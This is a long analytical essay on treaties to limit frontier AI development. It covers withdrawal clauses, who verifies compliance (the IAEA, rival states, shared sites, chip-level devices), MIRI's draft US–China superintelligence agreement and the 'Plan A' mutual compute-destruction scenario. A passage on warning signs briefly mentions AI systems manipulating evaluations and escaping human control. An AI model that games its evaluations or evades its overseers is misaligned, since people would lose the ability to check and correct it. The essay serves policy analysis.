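Finke chose the four-month notice period so that members could respond before an outsider finished a new data centre. Finke imagines an outsider that was well behind until it acquired enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. The period matches the four-month record for building a frontier facility, although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months. The right period would change if construction became faster, or if members could reliably prevent outsiders from adding compute.

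Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites require more. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years, which Japan gave.

A clause that allows withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances, like Finke's, largely lets the state that invokes it decide what counts as extraordinary. In 2002, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. President George W. Bush cited possible attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, along with the changes since the Soviet collapse. A party to an AI agreement could probably cite a rival's growing stock of chips similarly.

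If an agreement has no exit clause, a party might turn to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances under narrow conditions. Finke suggests that one likely case would be a non-party gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. But the article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, which would be hard to claim if negotiators had discussed this possibility.

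Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. That may underrate the clause's value to a member that expects to lose ground to another member. Such a country has less reason to refuse the agreement, or to cheat in secret, if it can leave lawfully before its disadvantage becomes permanent. Open withdrawal is also less dangerous than a breakout because the other parties can start preparing at once.

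The notice period must then be shorter than the time in which a rival could gain a lasting lead. In the version of Gan's example where the follower's response window also shrinks, the window is down to 3.86 months two years into the pause. If the follower then discovered a breakout by the leader and gave four months' notice, it would still be bound by the agreement when the window closed. The agreement would need a separate rule that let the follower restart immediately once inspectors had confirmed the breach.

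## Does checking compliance require a neutral inspector?

A country can restart its programme in response to a confirmed breach only if other countries accept the party that confirmed it. If American inspectors accuse China of a secret training run, China can reply that the United States wanted an excuse to race, and most other governments can't tell who is right. One remedy is an international agency that belongs to neither side. The rivals could also check each other, leave the checking to a third state or a jointly run site, or rely on devices attached to the chips.

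| Who checks | What they observe | Who sees it | Who pays | What a weak state gains or loses | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | Declared sites and records | Agency staff, who report to a governing board | All members, through a common budget | Gains findings it couldn't gather itself, but has few votes on the board | Decades of nuclear inspections, none for AI |
| Each rival | Whatever satellites, spies and agreed visits can reach | The other rival | Each rival, for its own effort | Hears only what the rivals pass on | Worked for warships and missiles |
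| Third state or shared site | Activity at the agreed place | The host, or staff from both sides | The parties jointly, or the third state | May gain a role as host, and pressure from both sides | Worked for a ceasefire line, design only for AI |
| Devices on chips | Selected facts about a computation | Whoever receives the device's report | Chip buyers, through the price | Can check claims without spies if it trusts the design | Design only between rival states |

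Neutrality may matter to the country under inspection, because inspectors will notice things they weren't sent to check and may report them to a rival. It may matter just as much to bystanders without satellites or a large spy service, because they depend on what others tell them about whether the great powers are complying.

### Transparency against security

Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, since each side could let the other inspect it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses a formal model to show when the risk that inspections will expose military secrets rules out an agreement.

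In their model, one country may arm in secret and another watches it. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and the watcher detects an unfinished attempt with probability τ. Success would gain the cheater G. Discovery would lose it S, the benefit of the deal. Leaving aside the discount on later payoffs, the country complies if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, k is 0.2, G is 10 and S is 3. The watcher then has to detect at least half of unfinished attempts. But greater openness also helps the watcher plan an attack or build the right weapons to counter its rival. Above some level of openness, the watcher would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If that level gives a 60% chance of detection, inspections with a 50% to 60% chance suit both countries. If it gives a 40% chance, no inspection is both thorough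 enough for the watcher and safe enough for its rival.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when inspection reveals only whether a state is complying, however tempting cheating is. They also treat the cost of monitoring as trivial next to the cost of arms, whereas in Gan's game the cost of monitoring can prevent an agreement.

Their evidence includes the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which needed no inspectors because spies could count the battleships under construction. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be put to military use and only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain resisted inspection partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

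AI partly resembles both cases. Satellites can find a large data centre, much as spies found battleships, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. A limit on the number of chips may therefore need less intrusive checks than a limit on training.

The theory probably explains why negotiations fail better than why some never start. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

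### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for a neutral AI inspectorate. According to the agency, it has two governing bodies: a General Conference of all members and a Board of Governors with 35 seats. Under its statute, as printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), each Board member has one vote, and decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority.

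The seats are not equally open to all countries. The outgoing Board designates some members for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the rest. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts how poorer countries objected to this from the start. In 1956 India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

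In 1957 the IAEA's Board included 23 of the agency's 60 members. Today it has 35 of about 180. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian countries began asking for more elected seats in 1977, and members adopted an enlargement in 1999, but it had not taken effect as of 2026. The Board acted much faster for China, agreeing in 1984 to add a designated seat without any discussion.

The agency's inspectors can therefore be impartial even though the Board that acts on their findings gives extra weight to the strongest states. An AI agency built on this pattern would reserve Board seats for the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to inspect.

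The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. An earlier UN commission tried to devise international control of atomic energy that would cover every state, including the superpowers. According to Mayhew, it spent six years debating how much access inspectors would have and what they could measure, and the UN dissolved it in 1952. The agency's record is therefore good evidence that a neutral body can inspect weaker states, but it gives little reason to think the strongest states would let inspectors in.

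The agency also depends on its members for information. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *Part III* of their study of hardware guarantees that national intelligence services have identified undeclared nuclear sites for the agency to investigate. One of their examples is a suspected reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in September 2007. The United States didn't brief the agency about it until April 2008. Even a neutral inspector can't look for a hidden site until it learns of it, and the states with the best satellites decide when that happens.

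### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear inspections in Iraq. A separate UN body, UNSCOM, searched for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries.

Saddam Hussein's government accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and it had some reason to. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, report that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but a search would also have revealed how his bodyguards protected him.

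Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide. That was a fair inference at the time, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspection if it had been safe, and that there would have been no war in 2003. This seems too confident, since by their own account the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and might have continued even with proof that Iraq had disarmed.

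The nuclear agency faced the opposite complaint, that it was too easy on Iraq. In March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He added that US-supplied documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Vice President Dick Cheney replied that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had missed Iraqi work before. It had overlooked a secret programme in the 1980s, but this time it was right. The invasion began within two weeks of ElBaradei's statement.

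ElBaradei's report still helped smaller members of the Security Council, which were under American pressure to support the war and had no comparable intelligence of their own. It gave them an independent reason to withhold their support. A neutral inspector can give weak states such a reason even when it can't restrain a strong one.

### Rivals as inspectors

The main limits on American and Soviet missiles did not rely on a neutral inspector. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman argue that similar talks succeeded in 1972 because satellites had become good enough to count missile silos.

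The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to check because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The negotiators settled on narrower visits. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. This is the best precedent for AI verification, because the two sides narrowed the measurement until it revealed little more than they needed to check compliance.

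Such arrangements last only as long as both rivals want them. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. There was no outside inspectorate to continue the process.

A rival may also be too lenient. NIPP, an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the agreement (NIPP 2026). Other countries would then not hear about a breach, even though it could endanger them too. The same problem could arise under a draft treaty on superintelligence that has the United States and China verify compliance separately.

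### A third state or a shared site

A third party doesn't have to be neutral for both sides to accept it. From 1976, American civilians watched the approaches to two mountain passes in Sinai that separated Egyptian and Israeli forces. The United States was Israel's main arms supplier, but Egypt wanted it there, partly because an American presence made an Israeli attack less likely. States can also inspect each other. In 1991, Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones.

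The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests jointly built and guarded data centres, which would apply a similar idea to AI. Rivals would run sensitive computations there, so neither would have to open its own military sites. Nobody has built one for this purpose. The parties could monitor only the computing done inside such a centre, so they would still need a count of the chips elsewhere.

A middle power might offer to host such a site, which would give it some influence and probably some technical knowledge. But most candidates buy their chips from one rival and trade heavily with the other, so either rival could threaten the host and make its neutrality hard to maintain in a crisis.

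### Devices in place of inspectors

Aarne and Petrie propose adding a small security processor, in a tamper-resistant casing, to each AI chip. The processor could report how much compute a training run had used, or which safety tests the developer had run, without disclosing the model. In a stricter version, the chip would block computations that broke the agreed rules.

The rivals would first have to trust the device. They could design it together and justify every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10%. Other countries could rely on the result as long as they thought the two blocs weren't colluding. Weaker states have some reason to worry about collusion, given how the superpowers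 worked together on nuclear weapons.

The device might spare countries the most intrusive visits to their data centres, but somebody would still have to inspect the chip factories. An international body would oversee the factories, with staff from each major bloc on site, and keep a register of chips and data centres. Intelligence services would keep searching for violations.

Aarne and Petrie also argue that an agreement checked in this way could last. They set the value of a kept agreement at 1 and that of winning an AI race at W, and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the country that cheats first has a probability p of winning if there is no catastrophe. Neither country gains by cheating if

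W(1 − d)p < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection would keep that chance closer to 50%, since the other country would resume its own programme almost at once. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56%. When d exceeds 1 − 1/W, no head start makes cheating worthwhile. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/W, which doesn't follow from its own condition.)

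The result depends on how bad defeat is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction, which makes cheating more tempting. If defeat were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the same reasoning would lower the limit from 74% to 61% (the 61% is a new calculation). The model also assumes that detection works, so it isn't evidence that the devices would work.

Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement to be more stable if chips only report than if they enforce rules. If one country escaped the enforced rules, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and that country could build up a long lead. When chips only report, the rivals can respond immediately.

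Enforced rules might give weaker states more of a say, though. Major powers would have to approve each change to the rules with a digital signature, and smaller states could share one signature as a bloc. The shared signature would in effect give smaller states a veto, which they don't have on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board.

Some simpler tools already exist. Recent chips let an evaluator run a private test on a developer's private model, using code that both have reviewed, so that each learns only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this privacy probably wouldn't survive every attack by a state. It reports that expert estimates for developing hardware that rival governments could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

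### National auditors

Counting compute doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues would rely mainly on national institutions to judge that. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it. The auditors would see at least some of a model's inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make sure development paused. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management.

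International inspectors play a smaller part in this plan. Scholefield and colleagues say only that an international institution "may be beneficial" for inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. They rank customs records and financial intelligence as the most feasible ways to verify compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections, and hardware.

The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, which shows that two governments can share this work. The precedent is limited, though, because the two countries are close allies, the companies had agreed to the tests, and neither institute could stop a release. Under the treaty, an institute might be able to examine only models developed in its own country, in which case the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model. In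 2025 China had no single official institute, though researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work. States without an institute might share a regional one, which would give them some expertise but probably no access to American or Chinese models.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a related objection, that independent evaluators inside companies may solve the problem within a laboratory but don't tell Washington whether Beijing is complying. Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering. She thinks cheating only has to be detectable and carry serious enough consequences that complying becomes the better strategy, and she doesn't look for a trusted inspector.

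Wagman would also have the two countries choose warning signs in advance and slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit for AI. The signs might include AI systems doing much more AI research on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, or a sharp rise in dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. Both governments would have a reason to accept these limits because neither gains from losing control of its systems.

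This avoids a dispute over values, but it may make inspection harder. Of Wagman's warning signs, only an unusual increase in computing power is likely to be visible from outside. To confirm the others, a rival would need evidence from inside the laboratory about its most advanced unreleased systems, the secrets the laboratory would least want to share.

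## Could the United States and China set the rules and press other states to join?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fifteen-article agreement that the United States and China would found and run, then persuade or press other states to join. It would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to continue safely. American and Chinese inspectors could examine AI developers' work in every member country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction.

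### What members would give up

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show officials its code and data and use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would also each have to approve the run in writing. A Brazilian laboratory would need the consent of two foreign governments for a run far smaller than the one that produced GPT-4. Companies could keep running their existing models, but no further training run on one of them could exceed 10²³ FLOP. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

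Members would also have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run would be impractical on a small unmonitored cluster.

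Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore restrict research that makes training much more efficient, along with the design of better AI chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in any member state and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

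### Two members, each with a veto

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say this membership reflects "the underlying geopolitical realities", since no AI agreement could work without both countries. They also say a small council can change the rules faster. The Council could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a director-general whom the Council appoints. In an emergency, the director-general can act alone to change the training thresholds, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

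| Subject | United States and China | Other parties | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments | Take effect when both agree | May recommend them, and may attend a review conference every three years | No say |
| Technical rules | Each can veto a change | Each has a representative in the division that defines restricted research | No say |
| Short-notice inspections | Each can block any inspection, including one on its own territory | May request one, and must give access within 24 hours | No duty to admit inspectors |
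| Monitoring data | Receive everything the Technical Body has | No right to the full data | None |
| Buying AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of approval | Presumption of refusal |
| Buying chipmaking equipment | Needs the Council's consensus | Needs the Council's consensus | Presumption of refusal |
| Regular budget | Pay all of it | Pay nothing | Pay nothing |

The draft's rules are fairly neutral, since the training limits are the same for every member, but its decision-making is not. An earlier version, from September 2025, came much closer to neutral decision-making. Article III of that version gave each party one vote in a conference that set policy and the budget. It also created a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A majority of that council could have ordered an inspection in the United States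 or China over the host's objection, whereas the later draft lets either country refuse.

Disputes work the same way. Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies it and the Council. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complainant can take it to the Council, which may demand extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement calls the Council a possible "neutral arbitrator". It might be neutral in a dispute between Brazil and India, but it acts by consensus and no article excludes an accused member from the decision, so it could find against China only if China agreed.

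Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to verify each other's compliance through their own intelligence services rather than depend on the Council. Members also promise not to interfere with satellites and similar means of observation. But a small state that suspected one of the two powers would have to ask the other for help.

### How other states would come in

MIRI describes the incentives to join in a separate post. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical support and help with costs. Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members might ban imports of outsiders' AI services. Outsiders could still rent chips in member states under monitoring, unless the coalition banned that too.

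The controls reach beyond AI hardware. Members would need the Technical Body's authorisation to sell outsiders other chips made at 28 nanometres or finer, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. If a country stayed out because it had no interest in frontier AI, its electronics industry could still depend on the coalition's permission. Its government might well join for that reason alone, in which case its signature would be little evidence of what it thought of the rules.

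Article XII allows any party to take "protective actions" when it has credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is developing or about to develop superintelligence. These actions can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies they must follow milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The party taking action must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action, but no party needs its approval first, and it could not condemn an American strike unless the United States voted to do so.

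Article II of the draft presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A non-member that trained a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 could fall under this presumption even if it only wanted a better chatbot. Scher and colleagues accept such broad rules because nobody can predict which training run will prove dangerous. They put the threat of force in writing because they think the threat deters better when everyone knows the conditions, and because written conditions may limit the misuse of force.

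Under the Vienna Convention's rule on coercion, threatening a state with an unlawful strike to make it join could void its accession, but using sanctions or export controls could not. Scher and colleagues justify strikes under the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which they think may have to include pre-emptive action against a danger this fast and large. The Charter grants that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed how early a state may act. A strike on a training run in a country that threatens nobody is harder to defend than a strike on an army about to invade. The members' promise not to treat these strikes as aggression also can't bind a country that never joined.

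Even a state that joins willingly consents in advance to later changes in the rules, because the two Council members can amend any article on their own and the amendment then applies to everyone. A member that objects can leave only if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, three times what Finke proposes, and during that year it must hand its large clusters and chipmaking equipment to Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. A state that joined to keep its chips would therefore lose them by leaving, and could still be a target for protective actions.

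Scher and colleagues defend the barrier to leaving by arguing that one departure could start a new race. The same terms apply to both founders, but nobody could make the United States surrender most of the world's AI compute if it chose to leave. The exit rule would therefore be easiest to enforce against the weaker members, even though they are the least likely to win a race.

### Why members could not simply declare their chips

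A milder agreement might ask governments and companies to declare their chips voluntarily. Scher and colleagues reject this because some owners would refuse, and governments that did cooperate still wouldn't believe each other. China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors also can't check how a chip is being used until they know where it is.

Scher and colleagues add that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the world's stock. By their figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. That is 0.15% of Epoch AI's median estimate for the number smuggled into China. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

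Breaking the limit does not necessarily mean building something dangerous. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 16 years for a run the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A few missing chips would therefore matter little at first. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after four years the same cluster could match that run in about ten weeks. Both figures are new calculations that ignore practical problems such as broken chips. The case against voluntary declaration is thus much stronger for an agreement meant to last decades than for one meant to last a year or two. It also depends on how well the research ban works.

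Governments would find chips by combining methods such as compulsory reporting, sales records, satellite images, electricity use and whistleblowers. They could also pay owners to move chips into monitored sites, which Scher and colleagues think might account for much of the domestic collection. Article V gives members 120 days to collect every covered cluster. That looks optimistic, since an appendix to the same draft allows two years for the smallest clusters.

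None of this requires forcing a state into the agreement. A government can join freely and then accept compulsory inspection, as non-nuclear states do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members can't be left to report on themselves, but that doesn't settle how states should become members.

### Could the two hold everyone else back?

Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their plan therefore depends on the coalition persuading nearly every other state to join, or preventing those that refuse from building anything dangerous.

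The two countries start from a strong position. By Epoch AI's latest estimate, about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States or China. Most countries with many advanced chips trade heavily with at least one of the two. Chips also wear out or become obsolete, so a country that stayed out of the agreement and couldn't buy replacements would fall further behind. There is a precedent in nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union stopped some states from acquiring when they worked together.

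But the remaining 18% is still a large number of chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone holds more than a million H100-equivalents, so the rest of the world must have at least a quarter of a million, and probably far more. These are spread over many countries, most of them friendly to Washington, and a single holdout probably wouldn't have them all. Still, 100,000 chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. Scher and colleagues argue that absolute numbers matter for hidden chips. If so, they matter here too. The coalition would need to bring in the larger holders very early, before export controls had time to work.

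The United States and China also don't control the supply chain alone. Besides TSMC in Taiwan, they depend on the Dutch company ASML, which makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits, and on two South Korean companies that make much of the memory. MIRI therefore counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the countries the coalition needs. These states could ask for a seat on the Council in return for their cooperation, and without that cooperation the threat to cut off other countries would be much weaker.

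Taiwan is the most difficult case. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and admit inspectors under a special arrangement. But sales of chipmaking equipment between parties need the Council's consensus, and sales to anyone else are refused by default and can be vetoed by any Council member. Beijing could therefore stop TSMC from buying new machines whether or not Taiwan counted as a party. Taiwan seems unlikely to accept this willingly, and the United States seems unlikely to accept it on Taiwan's behalf.

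Controls on research would probably be easier to evade than controls on chips, because a few specialists who moved to a non-member country could take valuable knowledge with them. MIRI proposes discouraging such moves, threatening researchers with arrest and paying former AI developers to do safer work. It thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the coalition's advantage in compute. That seems right for an isolated state, but less so for one that already had tens of thousands of chips and skilled researchers when the agreement began.

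MIRI's historical examples give mixed support for pressing states to join. It cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as models for dealing with holdouts. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences were not enough to stop it. The nuclear order has survived a few such failures, but they say there can't be any under an agreement on superintelligence.

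The two founders would also have to stay united. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat, and considers the usual comparison with non-proliferation treaties inadequate. An alliance can manage without neutral rules as long as its members fear the same thing, but it becomes fragile when one of them starts to fear its ally more than the shared threat. If a state friendly to China broke the rules, China could veto any Council measure against that state, and the United States would have to let the violation pass or act alone.

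For these reasons, the two countries could probably slow everyone else considerably if Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea helped. It is much less certain that they could do so for decades, because the coalition would have to hold through changes of government while algorithms improved outside it.

### Four objections

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants such an agreement. In the version they published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still said that the political will did not exist. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger could change governments' minds. It also proposes a gradual path, in which the two countries first share information and set up direct channels, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

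The events of 2026 give this reply some support. After a summer of serious AI incidents, the two governments agreed to a channel for communicating about them, which is roughly one of MIRI's early steps. They haven't agreed to give notice of training runs, which would reveal much more. Alarm has therefore led to cooperation, but so far only of the least demanding kind. Scher and colleagues regard a race to superintelligence as bad for both sides and the temptation to cheat as an illusion. A government that shared this view would face a trust dilemma and could agree fairly easily. A government that thought it could win the race safely would not, and the draft offers it little beyond the warning that it is mistaken.

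Americans might also object that the agreement gives up their country's lead. Scher and colleagues admit this and answer that racing would be worse. They may overstate the loss in one respect, because American companies would keep the best existing models and most of the chips to run them on, while Chinese developers could not lawfully train anything to match. But the United States would lose the chance to extend its lead with its hardware, and it would have to share control equally with a country that has far less compute. It would also have to accept a presumption in favour of selling AI chips to China, which would reverse much of its current policy. In Gan's game, a pause also holds for less time when the follower has more compute. Washington could at least use the Council to keep blocking sales of chipmaking equipment.

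Smaller states have the opposite complaint, that they would have almost no control over rules that bind them. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues answer mainly that the two leading powers will dominate any agreement, and that other countries with substantial resources will join only if it serves their interests, so they can bargain for a seat before they sign. This may work for France or Japan, but it offers little to a country with no chips and no chipmaker. Such a country would pay nothing towards the regular budget and would benefit from both superpowers being bound not to build a technology that might kill its citizens, but it couldn't stop the two powers from relaxing the ban later.

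Finally, governments could use the powers in the draft for authoritarian ends. They would gather AI hardware in monitored sites, track researchers' employment and decide which research is illegal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence (one that does what its makers want). They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards.

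That comparison is persuasive only if a race would produce a superintelligence that someone could control. If nobody could control it, as MIRI expects, the race threatens extinction rather than tyranny, and the case for the agreement has to rest on that. *Alignment to Evil* argues that authoritarians might capture whatever project built superintelligence after the shutdown, because governments would set the terms for ending it. Under the draft's consensus rule, neither power could lawfully start such a project alone. But the two could still divide the benefits between themselves, and no other member would have a vote on when the shutdown ended or who then built superintelligence.

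## Could mutual threats take the place of neutral rules?

Under MIRI's draft, a council of two would settle disputes, but Plan A, the scenario behind Gan's game, has no such council. Each country would regulate its own AI companies and could watch all the others' research. If the deal broke down, the United States and China could each destroy much of the other's computing power.

The AI Futures Project announced the scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, and the deal delays it until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project and co-wrote the scenario, explained the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded the same month. He thinks governments probably won't adopt the plan. In August, an interviewer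 for Lawfare gave his latest estimate as 18%.

### How the deal would run

The two governments start in 2029 with a pause of about six months while they set up verification. Each declares its AI chips and lets the other inspect them. The project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. The chips then go to licensed sites that both sides audit, and inspectors at the factories make sure new chips go there too.

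Data centres that serve customers would run much as they do now, but slow connections between their chips would make large training runs impractical. Research and training would move to separate sites, whose operators would publish logs of all their work, including how they designed and trained each model. The operators would keep the finished models secret so that terrorists couldn't remove the safeguards.

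The two countries raise a common ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. By about 2035, AI systems match the best human experts in nearly every profession. The countries then pause until 2040 while these systems help work out how to make superintelligence safe.

If AI companies published their research, outsiders could do much of the checking that other proposals assign to a neutral inspector. Kokotajlo distrusts ordinary auditors because they might misunderstand the purpose of a training run, or leave a company unchecked for a month between visits. If the logs were public, rival companies would have strong reason to look for dangers in each other's work. A country without satellites or spies could hire an expert to read the logs, which would give it more access to the evidence than the atomic energy agency does.

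The logs would still have to be complete. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would need to trust the initial chip counts, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, much of the verification technology is behind schedule or not yet started. Kokotajlo replies that the two countries could begin today by switching off their machines and sending people to check that the machines were cold, though this would be very expensive.

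The untraced 1.5% of chips is a harder problem. Alexander reports that the project calculated a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the large open ones to get there within months, and should be even more afraid of having no deal. That is a good answer to people who would rather race, but it does less to show that the deal would hold, because a secret programme could copy the published research. If that research included a much more efficient training method, governments couldn't take it back.

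### Holding each other's chips hostage

According to Friedman, the project estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Countries would keep building data centres in the meantime, so a later race would start with far more hardware than one in 2029. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much compute might make AI research three times as fast, and a hundred times as much might make it ten times as fast. With a hundred times the compute, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 could take about five weeks, so a failed deal might be worse than no deal.

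To prevent this, Plan A would let either power destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Both would return to roughly their 2029 hardware, which would also undo the growth in compute that shortens the pause in Gan's game.

Kokotajlo would combine two ways of letting each country put the other's AI chips out of use. Engineers would design new chips to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. In case somebody found a way around the codes, American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each power could seize the other's data centres fairly easily, though the owners would presumably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. Without it, he fears, governments might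 fire missiles at data centres near each other's cities and start a world war.

A government that destroyed its rival's chips would have to expect the same in return. Kokotajlo wants that loss to be large, so that nobody threatens to destroy data centres over a tariff. But Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that the threat would deter much. A country that broke this deal might bet that its rival wouldn't wreck its own economy to punish it, whereas a country that launches nuclear missiles has to expect retaliation.

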